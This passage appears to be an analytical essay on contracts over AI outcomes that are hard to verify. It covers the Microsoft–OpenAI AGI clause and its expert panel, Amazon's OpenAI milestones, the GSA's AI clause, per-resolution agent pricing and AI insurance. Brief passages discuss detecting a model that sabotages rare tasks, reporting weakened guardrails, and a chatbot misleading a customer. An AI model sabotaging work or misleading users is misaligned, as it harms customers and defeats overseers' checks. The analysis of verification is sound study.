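| Board's power, public by 2023 | OpenAI's board | The same access, and other commercial terms | OpenAI |
| Profit test, reportedly agreed in 2023 | Reportedly OpenAI, with Microsoft's consent | Microsoft's rights | OpenAI, if Microsoft consented |
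| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, research rights, exclusivity | OpenAI, if the panel agreed |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the revenue share goes | No payment | Nobody, as far as the published terms go |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of each version of the clause. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement did not specify a test for AGI or who would decide whether it had been reached.

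By 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that its board would determine when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms did not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore controlled a decision from which it stood to gain. By falsely declaring AGI, it could have kept its best new model to itself or sold it through Microsoft's rivals, leaving Microsoft with only the older technology. Microsoft would have gained if OpenAI had reached AGI and its board had not declared it.

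In the simple theory, a party that benefits from giving a particular answer always gives it. But OpenAI did not declare that it had reached AGI before the clause ended, most likely because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power and wanted to preserve the relationship. A court might also have punished a declaration made in bad faith. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft would have become a weaker safeguard as it found other backers. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI might one day hand its investors a cheque for their capped return and say goodbye, leaving them no legal recourse.

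Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make the definition of AGI more concrete with a profit test. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that under a 2023 agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100bn.

This definition of AGI has a lot of basis risk, because the trigger can easily fail to match whether AGI has been built. A company might earn $100bn from a very good coding assistant that can do little else, or build a true AGI and give it away. The definition makes more sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it in full.

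The reported profit test was also harder to verify than it looks, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, which is a forecast that accountants can't check by counting profits already made. Wired reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had to approve OpenAI's claim to have met the test. That would have stopped a false claim, but Microsoft could also have blocked a true one, and would have had a strong incentive to do so.

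### An expert panel

OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* emphasised that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. The deal with Microsoft came with OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary for-profit company. Fortune reported that the conversion had taken nearly a year to negotiate and had strained relations between the two firms.

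The companies also reduced what was at stake. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so the panel could not cut Microsoft off from them. Three things still depended on its finding:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive position of its cloud service, Azure, in giving other companies' software access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
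- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would spread the payments over a longer period than before.

The news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. At that rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2bn on every $10bn of revenue, and it could keep that money after a positive finding.

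OpenAI also had some reason to delay a true declaration of AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before a declaration, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power, which a declaration would presumably have lifted. But these limits were far above the size of the systems that leading labs were then training, and a fifth of its revenue surely mattered more to OpenAI.

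Under the announced terms, the panel's work began only when OpenAI declared AGI. This is sensible when the lab benefits from the declaration, because the lab has to make its case and nobody pays for a panel until there is a claim to check. A contract that charged a lab for unsafe behaviour would have to let the customer call the panel, because the lab would never declare its own behaviour unsafe.

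### When an expert's finding binds

Lawyers call this arrangement expert determination. The parties agree that a specialist will answer a particular question and that they will accept the answer. Businesses use it to value shares, review rents and settle the accounts after a company is sold. An expert can usually investigate alone and gets authority from the contract, whereas an arbitrator hears evidence and argument from both sides and makes an award governed by legislation. The expert's finding is binding if the parties agreed it would be, typically by calling it "final and binding".

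English courts then interfere very little. In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a surveyor valued a lease at £10,000 and other surveyors later put it at well under half that. The Court of Appeal held the landlord to the original figure because the parties had agreed to accept the surveyor's valuation and nobody alleged fraud or collusion. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1989), the same court held that a mistake matters only if the expert has materially departed from the instructions, for instance by valuing shares in the wrong company. The judge in *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991) put it more simply, saying that an expert's wrong answer still binds the parties unless the expert answered the wrong question.

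Parties can widen these grounds by agreeing that a finding will not bind them if it contains an obvious error. They can also dispute what the expert had authority to decide. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Penton v Informa* (2018) that an expert normally has authority to decide a specific factual dispute within their expertise, but not the parties' legal claims. A losing party will therefore try to present its complaint as a question about what the contract means.

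An expert panel can make an unverifiable state usable in a contract. A court that cannot tell whether a model is AGI can still establish that the panel found it to be AGI, and order payment on that basis. A loose definition makes the panel's finding harder to challenge. If the contract specified a score of 90% on a named test and the panel used a different test, the losing party could argue that the panel had answered the wrong question. That objection would be harder to make if the contract asked only whether the system outperformed people at most valuable work, because almost any honest answer would address that question. But a loose definition also makes the choice of panel members very important, since their own idea of AGI determines who gets the money.

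Microsoft and OpenAI published almost nothing about the expert panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that they had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's announcement also did not explain who would appoint the experts, what access they would have to the models, whether their finding would be final, or which jurisdiction's law would apply.

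It also left out whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal, which could matter as much as the quality of the panel. Suppose each panel has a 10% chance of accepting a false claim of AGI, and OpenAI may make a new claim every six months. If the panels' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten panels accepts a false claim over five years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Keeping the same experts would lower that figure because their errors would no longer be independent. Charging OpenAI heavily for a failed claim would lower it too.

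### The end of the clause

The panel lasted six months in its published form. In a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. No money or rights changed hands, but the statement showed that the contract contained a definition, which the public had never seen.

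The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had played down the idea of a company declaring its own AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would define what that meant when the time came. Putting off the definition is reasonable for a research programme, but a contract needs one before the parties know whom it will benefit.

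On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft will no longer share revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

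Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are clearly right about the revenue share. But the announcement did not cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, which were to end early if the panel verified AGI, so the panel may still have a small role under the unpublished contract.

Under the October terms, Microsoft's revenue share could have stopped in 2027 if the panel had found AGI by then, or continued past 2030 if it had not. The companies replaced this arrangement with a fixed end date and a maximum. When nobody can verify a state, the theory predicts a payment that does not vary with it, and the new terms are close to that. The amount still varies with revenue, which accountants can check.

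Microsoft also benefits through its shares in OpenAI, of which it held roughly 27% in October 2025. Those shares become more valuable if AGI is profitable, whether or not anyone can define AGI. Shares can't substitute for a safety contract as easily. An accident may lower a company's share price, but the harm to customers or the public can be much larger than the company's lost profits.

### Amazon's $35bn

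On the day of the February joint statement, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Amazon would invest $15bn on 31 March, subject to some closing conditions. It would have to invest a further $35bn if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares on the US stock market, whichever came first, and it could choose to invest sooner. If neither event had happened by the end of 2028, the obligation would lapse.

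The contract for the second part, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is public, but Amazon blacked out key definitions, including that of the "Mandatory Funding Event". OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of this event, and Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice. The published text provides for no panel or auditor to check whether the event has happened, although the hidden definition might. Disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, without a jury.

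A listing is a much easier trigger to check, because anybody can look up the date of a public filing. Payment is due four weeks after OpenAI gives notice of its plans to list, or five business days after it publicly files its registration statement with the SEC, whichever is later.

Either side can ask the court to order the other to complete the purchase. Damages cannot exceed the unpaid part of Amazon's $35bn, except for intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. Amazon.com guarantees the debt of the subsidiary that signed the deal, so OpenAI is protected if the subsidiary defaults. The commitment also lapses if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies properly ends. That agreement is not public, so, as GeekWire observed, outsiders cannot know what could end it.

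OpenAI would gain most from a false notice when its shares had fallen. Amazon had the right to buy 50.9 million shares at a fixed price of about $688 each. If they were worth $900, Amazon would gain about $10.8bn by buying, so it would have reason to buy even without a milestone. At $500, it would prefer to wait, and a notice from OpenAI would cost it about $9.6bn. OpenAI would probably also find it hardest to raise money elsewhere then. The main deterrent in the published text is the exception for fraud, which means the cap on damages would not protect OpenAI if it knowingly invented a milestone. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must also certify that the company has kept its promises under the deal.

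Another hidden term, concerning a "Specified Event", is closer to what a safety contract would need. While such an event lasts, it appears to suspend Amazon's duty to pay. OpenAI must use its best reasonable efforts to report the event within two business days of its senior management learning of it, even though the report could delay billions of dollars in payments. The AGI panel never had to deal with a party reporting against its own interest. The threat of a fraud claim gives OpenAI some incentive to be honest, but Amazon would have to learn of the event by other means and then prove that OpenAI's managers had known.

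### Was the hidden milestone AGI?

Amazon's filings do not identify the milestone. Its report to the SEC refers only to "specified milestones", and its next quarterly report repeats that wording, as quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). The idea that the milestone was AGI comes from the press. The Information reported in February that the conditions might include a public listing or AGI, and GeekWire noted similar speculation by The Verge and others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred to a "technological milestone", which could mean AGI or something far more modest.

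Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire read this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. His words do not quite rule one out, because the clause would start Amazon's payment when OpenAI reached AGI, not stop the deal. Amazon's announcement is better evidence against such a clause. Amazon said it expected to invest the $35bn "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", which would have been a very confident forecast if the condition had been AGI.

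We can't tell from the redactions whether the milestone was verifiable. A judge could read the full contract, and the hidden term might be as vague as the Charter's definition or as simple as a sales figure.

Amazon has since paid the full $35bn. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had invested $13.7bn in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3bn after 30 June. Amazon did not say which route had led to the payments.

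A listing almost certainly did not trigger the payment. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but a confidential filing does not make the payment due, and OpenAI had not gone public when Amazon reported that it had paid. In September, Garfinkle's (2026) *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* reported that the listing would have to wait until the following year.

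The remaining explanations are the milestone and Amazon's own choice. If OpenAI had reported a milestone in the second quarter, Amazon would ordinarily have had to buy all the remaining shares within days, but it bought only 39% of them. The $13.7bn purchase was therefore probably voluntary. However, the contract also allows a partial purchase when the law prevents Amazon from buying everything at once, the parties can agree on different dates, and Amazon blacked out the end of the sentence about milestone payments. The $21.3bn purchase that followed could also have been voluntary, or OpenAI could have met the milestone in July.

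## The US government's AI contract clause of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, a clause on language models became mandatory in new AI contracts of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, lets the government test a model itself instead of leaving the judgment to outside experts, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with the question of AGI. The government can also stop using the model at any time. If it ends the contract because of a breach, it can charge the contractor for part of the cost of removing the model.

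This makes the buyer the verifier. The government uses the model every day, so it can see many faults directly. But it also has a financial, and sometimes political, interest in the answer.

### The order and the memo

The clause grew out of concern about political bias. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the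 cost of taking the model out of service.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, explained in memorandum M-26-04 how to carry out the order. Agencies were to make compliance with the principles material to payment. That wording matters under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, if the falsehood is material, meaning roughly that it could influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself prove materiality, but counts as evidence of it.

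The Act can reach a lab that secretly alters a test result, while an ordinary payment clause cannot if only the lab knows the truth. If a lab did this to win a $10m order, and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the lab would owe $30m before penalties. An employee who exposed the fraud by suing on the government's behalf would usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, or $4.5m to $9m here, which is a strong reason to speak up. The Act also covers deliberate ignorance, so it is risky for a lab to avoid looking for problems. But a lab that honestly reports its tests and then supplies a model that behaves badly has made no false claim.

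### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published two drafts before it settled on the final text.

| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor's main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate and objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
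| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most favourable to the government in several ways. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and it barred the system from refusing a task on the basis of the contractor's discretionary policies. Many of the safety refusals that labs build into their models rest on such policies. A buyer who is also the verifier decides what counts as bad behaviour, so under this draft a contractor could have been in breach because its model was too cautious.

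The timing added to contractors' unease. GSA released the draft just after agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, as part of what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June, when it asked for comments on a revised clause in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, pointed out that the rules on bias had become stricter. The revision removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its supplier's normal practices.

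The June draft also gave contractors more protection against a hasty termination. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it had received specific written notice of the problem and failed to fix it. The government would have to disclose enough information for the contractor to understand the finding and respond.

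GSA released the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an official departure from its own regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles the government's data. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" had almost disappeared from the clause. The contractor now has to make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty.

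The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. But the contractor's main duty concerns accurate answers, so a contractor whose model fails a safety test might not be in breach. The government's surest response would then be to suspend the model.

### Seven days' notice

One duty concerns safety directly. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. The duty requires a party to report against its own interest, like the "Specified Event" in Amazon's deal with OpenAI.

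Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, emphasised that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. The government may therefore get its warning after the weaker model has gone into use. A contractor that does not test for weaker guardrails may never have anything to report.

The government's own tests help here because they do not depend on the contractor's honesty. The government can test the system its staff use, with the same settings, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the old model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests and the new one refuses 80%, the government can find this out by giving both models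 the same requests, whatever the contractor has reported. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the arrangement, but warns that a buyer with no tests of its own gets little from it.

### Why contractors objected

Contractors' complaints about the June draft mostly concerned verification. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no existing model can always be truthful, so an absolute duty would make even careful contractors liable for a known weakness of the technology. It also argued that nobody could test whether a model was "neutral" and "nonpartisan", so officials would apply the words inconsistently. Bidders also could not work out how much they stood to lose, because GSA had left the cap blank and set no period for fixing a fault.

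Undisclosed tests made this worse. Under the March draft, the government owned the questions and scoring methods and had no duty to reveal them. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required disclosure only when the government relied on biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) objected that this exposed companies to arbitrary termination. If a contractor learns only that its model failed 60 of 1,000 questions, it cannot tell whether the questions were ambiguous, whether the scoring was wrong, or which part of the model to fix.

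Many contractors also sell products built on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that these contractors cannot retrain the model and often learn about changes only from published release notes. The big labs sell on standard terms and rarely accept extra duties for a single customer.

Some companies opposed the whole approach. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

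### The government's reasons

The executive order presents the principles as a condition on what the government buys. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. At a July listening session described by Alston & Bird, GSA officials gave a more practical aim, which was to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence. A spokesperson later said the final changes were meant to cut duplicated work, clarify duties and make the clause commercially workable.

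The government also has a good reason to keep its tests secret. A lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without improving its other behavior, and the government then learns very little from the score. But the government could publish sample questions and its scoring rules while keeping the actual test questions secret. This would address much of the contractors' complaint and weaken the test only slightly.

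*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the final wording's retreat from the principles, which she considered unworkable both technically and as contract terms. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" to reject views they disliked. The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still supply documents about them on request.

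### How a contractor contests a termination

If the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides that the contractor is in breach, the government can terminate the contract for cause, which is what a termination for default is called when the product is commercial. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the contractor can appeal the decision within 90 days to a board of contract appeals, which for GSA is the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, or sue within 12 months in the US Court of Federal Claims. It generally cannot switch from one to the other after starting. In both, the judges look at the facts afresh and do not defer to the contracting officer's findings.

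The government also bears the burden of proving that a default termination was justified, even though the contractor brings the case, as a federal appeals court held in *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987). If the government succeeds, the contractor can still escape liability by proving a valid excuse, such as a cause beyond its control. But the government can rely on any ground that existed when it ended the contract, including one that the contracting officer never mentioned.

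If a contractor successfully challenges a termination for cause, the court treats the termination as one "for convenience", which the government may order even if the contractor has not breached the contract. The contractor does not get its contract back. If it had done 40% of the work on a $10m order, it would typically receive $4m plus its reasonable costs of stopping, but no profit on the remaining $6m. It would not owe decommissioning costs, which apply only after a termination for cause.

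These rules make it hard to win a case with a secret test. To prove a breach, the government has to put its results in evidence, and the contractor's lawyers can ask for the questions and the scoring method, usually under a confidentiality order. The government can then argue about particular answers instead of asking the court to trust a score. The law on default terminations also puts the burden of proof on a customer who can see what happened, which was the cheapest arrangement in the $10m order.

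Suspension is much harder to contest. Under the June draft, a contractor could have argued that it had fixed the problem and that the suspension should end. The final clause attaches no condition to the right to suspend, so a court has little to examine.

### A buyer who judges its own case

A finding of breach can save the government money. Suppose an agency wants to switch to a better model, and removing the old one will cost $2m. If the agency ends the contract for convenience, it pays the $2m plus the contractor's costs of stopping. If it can establish a breach, the contractor pays the $2m. An agency under political pressure may have other reasons to find fault, and it can do so more easily because it is free to choose what it tests for.

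False findings are unfair to the contractor and also weaken its reason to be careful. Suppose the government finds a breach in 90% of cases when the lab's model has behaved badly, but also in 40% of cases when it has behaved well. In the $10m order, a lab that does the safety work has a 2% chance that its model behaves badly, and therefore a 41% chance of a finding against it. If the lab skips the work, those chances rise to 10% and 45%. The $0.6m of work reduces the chance of a finding by only four percentage points, so the penalty has to be $15m instead of $7.5m to make the work worthwhile.

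Appeals reduce this problem, but they are slow and expensive, so a small contractor may accept a finding it could have overturned. The presumption that officials act in good faith also makes it hard to win by proving a political motive. A contractor accused of breach does not need to prove one, because the government must prove the breach. But if the government ends the contract for convenience, the contractor has almost no argument other than political motive.

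The government's need for suppliers may restrain it more than the courts do. Only a few labs make the most capable models, and the government is a small part of their market. In its comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of government work. GSA then softened most of the terms that companies had criticized. This is fairly good evidence that suppliers have bargaining power when the government writes a contract, though a single contractor has less once a dispute has begun. The break with Anthropic shows that the government will sometimes give up a leading supplier.

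### A cap of 25%

On a $10m order, the cap limits decommissioning costs to $2.5m, a third of the $7.5m that would make the safety work worthwhile. At $2.5m, the $0.6m of work saves the lab only $0.2m on average. The lab may owe less, because it pays only the reasonable cost of removing the model. That cost depends on how deeply the agency has built the model into its systems, and little on how much harm the model did.

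The move to "reasonable efforts" changes the calculation a little. If a court could tell perfectly whether the lab had done the work, a careful lab would owe nothing even in the bad state, while a careless one would face a 10% chance of paying. A $6m penalty would then be enough, but the cap is well below that too.

A termination for cause can cost the contractor much more than the decommissioning bill. The government may be able to recover the extra cost of buying a replacement, although the standard terms for commercial contracts generally exclude consequential losses from products it has already accepted. The contractor also loses future sales, because Congress requires the government to keep a database of default terminations, which officials check before they award larger contracts. For a lab that values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, lost profits of $1.25m a year would make up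 the missing $5m. A lab that sells to many agencies could easily lose that much.

The threat of lost sales encourages labs to make models safer only if sales depend on how the models behave. The government broke with Anthropic after a dispute over the limits the company had placed on military use of its models. A lab that expects politics to decide its federal sales has less reason to spend money on doing well in the government's tests.

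Suspension may be the stronger incentive, but only while much of the price is still unpaid. It can cost the contractor a lot if the government pays for each use, but it may cost nothing until renewal if the government has bought a year's licences in advance.

The cap does limit the damage from false findings. If a careful contractor faced a 5% risk of a false finding whenever its model had behaved well, a $7.5m penalty would add about $0.37m to its expected costs on each order, and it would want a higher price in return. A $2.5m penalty would add about $0.12m. The cap also reduces what the government can gain by calling an ordinary change of supplier a breach. A low cap is a sensible precaution when the buyer judges its own case, but it means that contractors' incentive to take care must come mostly from the threat of suspension and lost sales.

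GSA's cap also rises with the price of the order, though the possible harm may not. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Under the new clause, the cap on an order at that price would be 25 cents.

The contractor pays, and it may not be the company that trained the model. If a reseller holds the $10m order and the lab's standard terms exclude liability, the reseller owes up to $2.5m for behaviour it could do little to change. The lab could have reduced the risk, but the termination costs it only lost sales.

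## Per-outcome prices, warranties and insurance for AI systems

Under the government's clause, a contractor can owe money when its model does badly. Some companies that sell AI for customer service instead charge only when the system does well. Insurers also sell policies that pay when an AI system falls short of its maker's promises, or when somebody sues over what it did. In all of these contracts, payment depends on something easier to establish than what the buyer cares about.

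### Ninety-nine cents a resolution

Intercom sells businesses an AI agent called Fin, which can answer their customers' questions and carry out tasks, and charges $0.99 for each "resolution". According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. It drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

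A business pays 99 cents when a customer gives up in frustration and closes the window, just as it does when a customer is satisfied, unless Fin detects the frustration first and hands the conversation to a person. When a business runs Fin on another company's helpdesk software, Fin's terms count 24 hours of silence as a resolution. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge that applies "only when a customer confirms" the answer worked, which would be a better deal for the buyer than the actual terms.

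*Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) found that other vendors count outcomes differently. The table combines the prices Mitchell reports with the vendors' own terms for Fin and Zendesk.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | What counts | Does silence count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more help | Yes |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | No follow-up for 72 hours, and a language model judges that the agent met the request | Only if the language model agrees |
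| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | The customer says the case is resolved | No |
| Crescendo | $1.50 (typical) | The ticket is closed and the customer became more satisfied during the conversation | Not by itself |

Sierra, a rival that sells to large companies, has no standard definition. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company agrees the criteria with each customer in advance and usually charges nothing for a conversation that it fails to resolve or passes to a person.

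The definition of a resolved conversation can matter more than the price. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. It solves the problem in 600, another 100 customers give up without a word, and 300 ask for a person. If the vendor charges 99 cents per resolution and counts silence as one, it bills for 700 conversations, including the 100 in which the customer gave up, and the business pays $1.16 for each problem solved. If the vendor charges $2 and counts only an explicit yes, and 40% of the satisfied customers give one, it bills for 240 conversations and the business pays 80 cents for each problem solved.

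Intercom and Zendesk both do their own counting, but buyers can check the count. Intercom lets a business look up every conversation it paid for, and in May 2026 Zendesk (2026) added a similar list. Checking can be worthwhile. In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer who checked 100 tickets said the agent had not really resolved about 30% of them. This is a single complaint about an earlier version of the counting rules.

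Reading the transcripts does not always show whether an answer was true. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. A passenger who believes a false answer has no reason to ask for a human agent. Under Fin's terms, that conversation would count as resolved, and the vendor would earn 99 cents for it. Waiting longer before counting a conversation as resolved helps a little, because some errors come to light within weeks. Mitchell notes that many contact centres count a case as resolved only if the customer has not called back within 30 days, whereas the vendors wait at most 72 hours.

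Buyers seem aware of these problems. Mitchell cites an HFS Research survey in which 76% of large companies buying customer-service software were open to paying by outcome, but only 5% had signed such a contract by July 2026.

### Warranties that wait for the right answer

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, when it wrote a policy for a model that detects fraud. Under its product aiSure, an AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re bears the cost if the model falls short. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version of aiSure with a limit of €15m, as Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*.

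The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of performance thresholds from Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting. A model that values houses might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, and a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy states the threshold, and the parties compare the model's predictions with what happened.

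House valuation suits this kind of contract very well because the sale price is known later and neither party controls it. A court would need only the lists of predictions and sale prices. Fraud detection is harder to verify because some of the fraud a model misses may never be discovered. Suppose a model catches 9,700 of 10,000 fraudulent transactions, or 97%, which is below the guarantee. If nobody ever notices 150 of the 300 it missed, the recorded rate is 9,700 out of 9,850, or 98.5%, and the policy pays nothing, which is a form of basis risk that favours the insurer.

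A business can also insure an AI model that it uses itself. In an example from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. No human valued the property, so somebody has to work out what a competent valuer would have said. Courts answer questions like that in negligence cases with the help of expert witnesses, but doing so costs much more than looking up a sale price.

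According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these policies can pay on measured performance alone, whether or not anyone is legally liable. This makes them the closest thing on the market to a contract on how a model behaves. But Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events", and most outcomes that worry people in AI safety are rare and severe.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the number of errors in 1,000 checked answers rises from about 50 to about 150, which is easy to detect. But if a model sabotages one task in 100,000 and a bad update doubles that rate, an inspector who checks 100,000 tasks has a 26% chance of finding two or more cases before the update and a 59% chance after it. That result is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse. The inspector would also have to recognise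 sabotage on sight, because no later event reveals the right answer the way a sale reveals a house's price.

### Cover that waits for a claim

Liability insurance, by contrast, pays when somebody makes a claim against the insured business, so a court ruling, or a settlement negotiated in anticipation of one, establishes what the business owes. The insurer Chubb argues in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that most AI losses will look like ordinary claims. If a criminal uses a faked voice to steal a company's payroll, for example, the loss is still a crime loss. A court often does not need to know why the AI did what it did. In Air Canada's case, it was enough to compare the chatbot's words with the airline's real policy.

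Armilla, a Toronto company that arranges cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London, started selling AI liability insurance in 2025. According to Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, its first policies paid only if a mistake led to a lawsuit and the insurer judged that the AI had performed worse than initially expected, for instance because a chatbot's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that had been 85% accurate from the start would not have met the second condition. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected.

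The second condition protects the insurer from paying for errors it expected. But the insurer decides whether the condition is met and saves money by saying no, much as the government can save money by finding a breach.

In January 2026 Armilla raised its limit to $25m and widened its cover (Armilla AI, 2026). The company now lists cover for claims over hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), wrong decisions by agents and leaks of confidential data, and for the cost of defending regulatory investigations. In a current example from Armilla, a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy, customers bring a class action, and the insurance pays the settlement and agreed legal costs. The example does not mention a decline in accuracy, which suggests that Armilla has relaxed the second condition.

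| Cover | What triggers payment | Who or what settles it | Highest reported limit |
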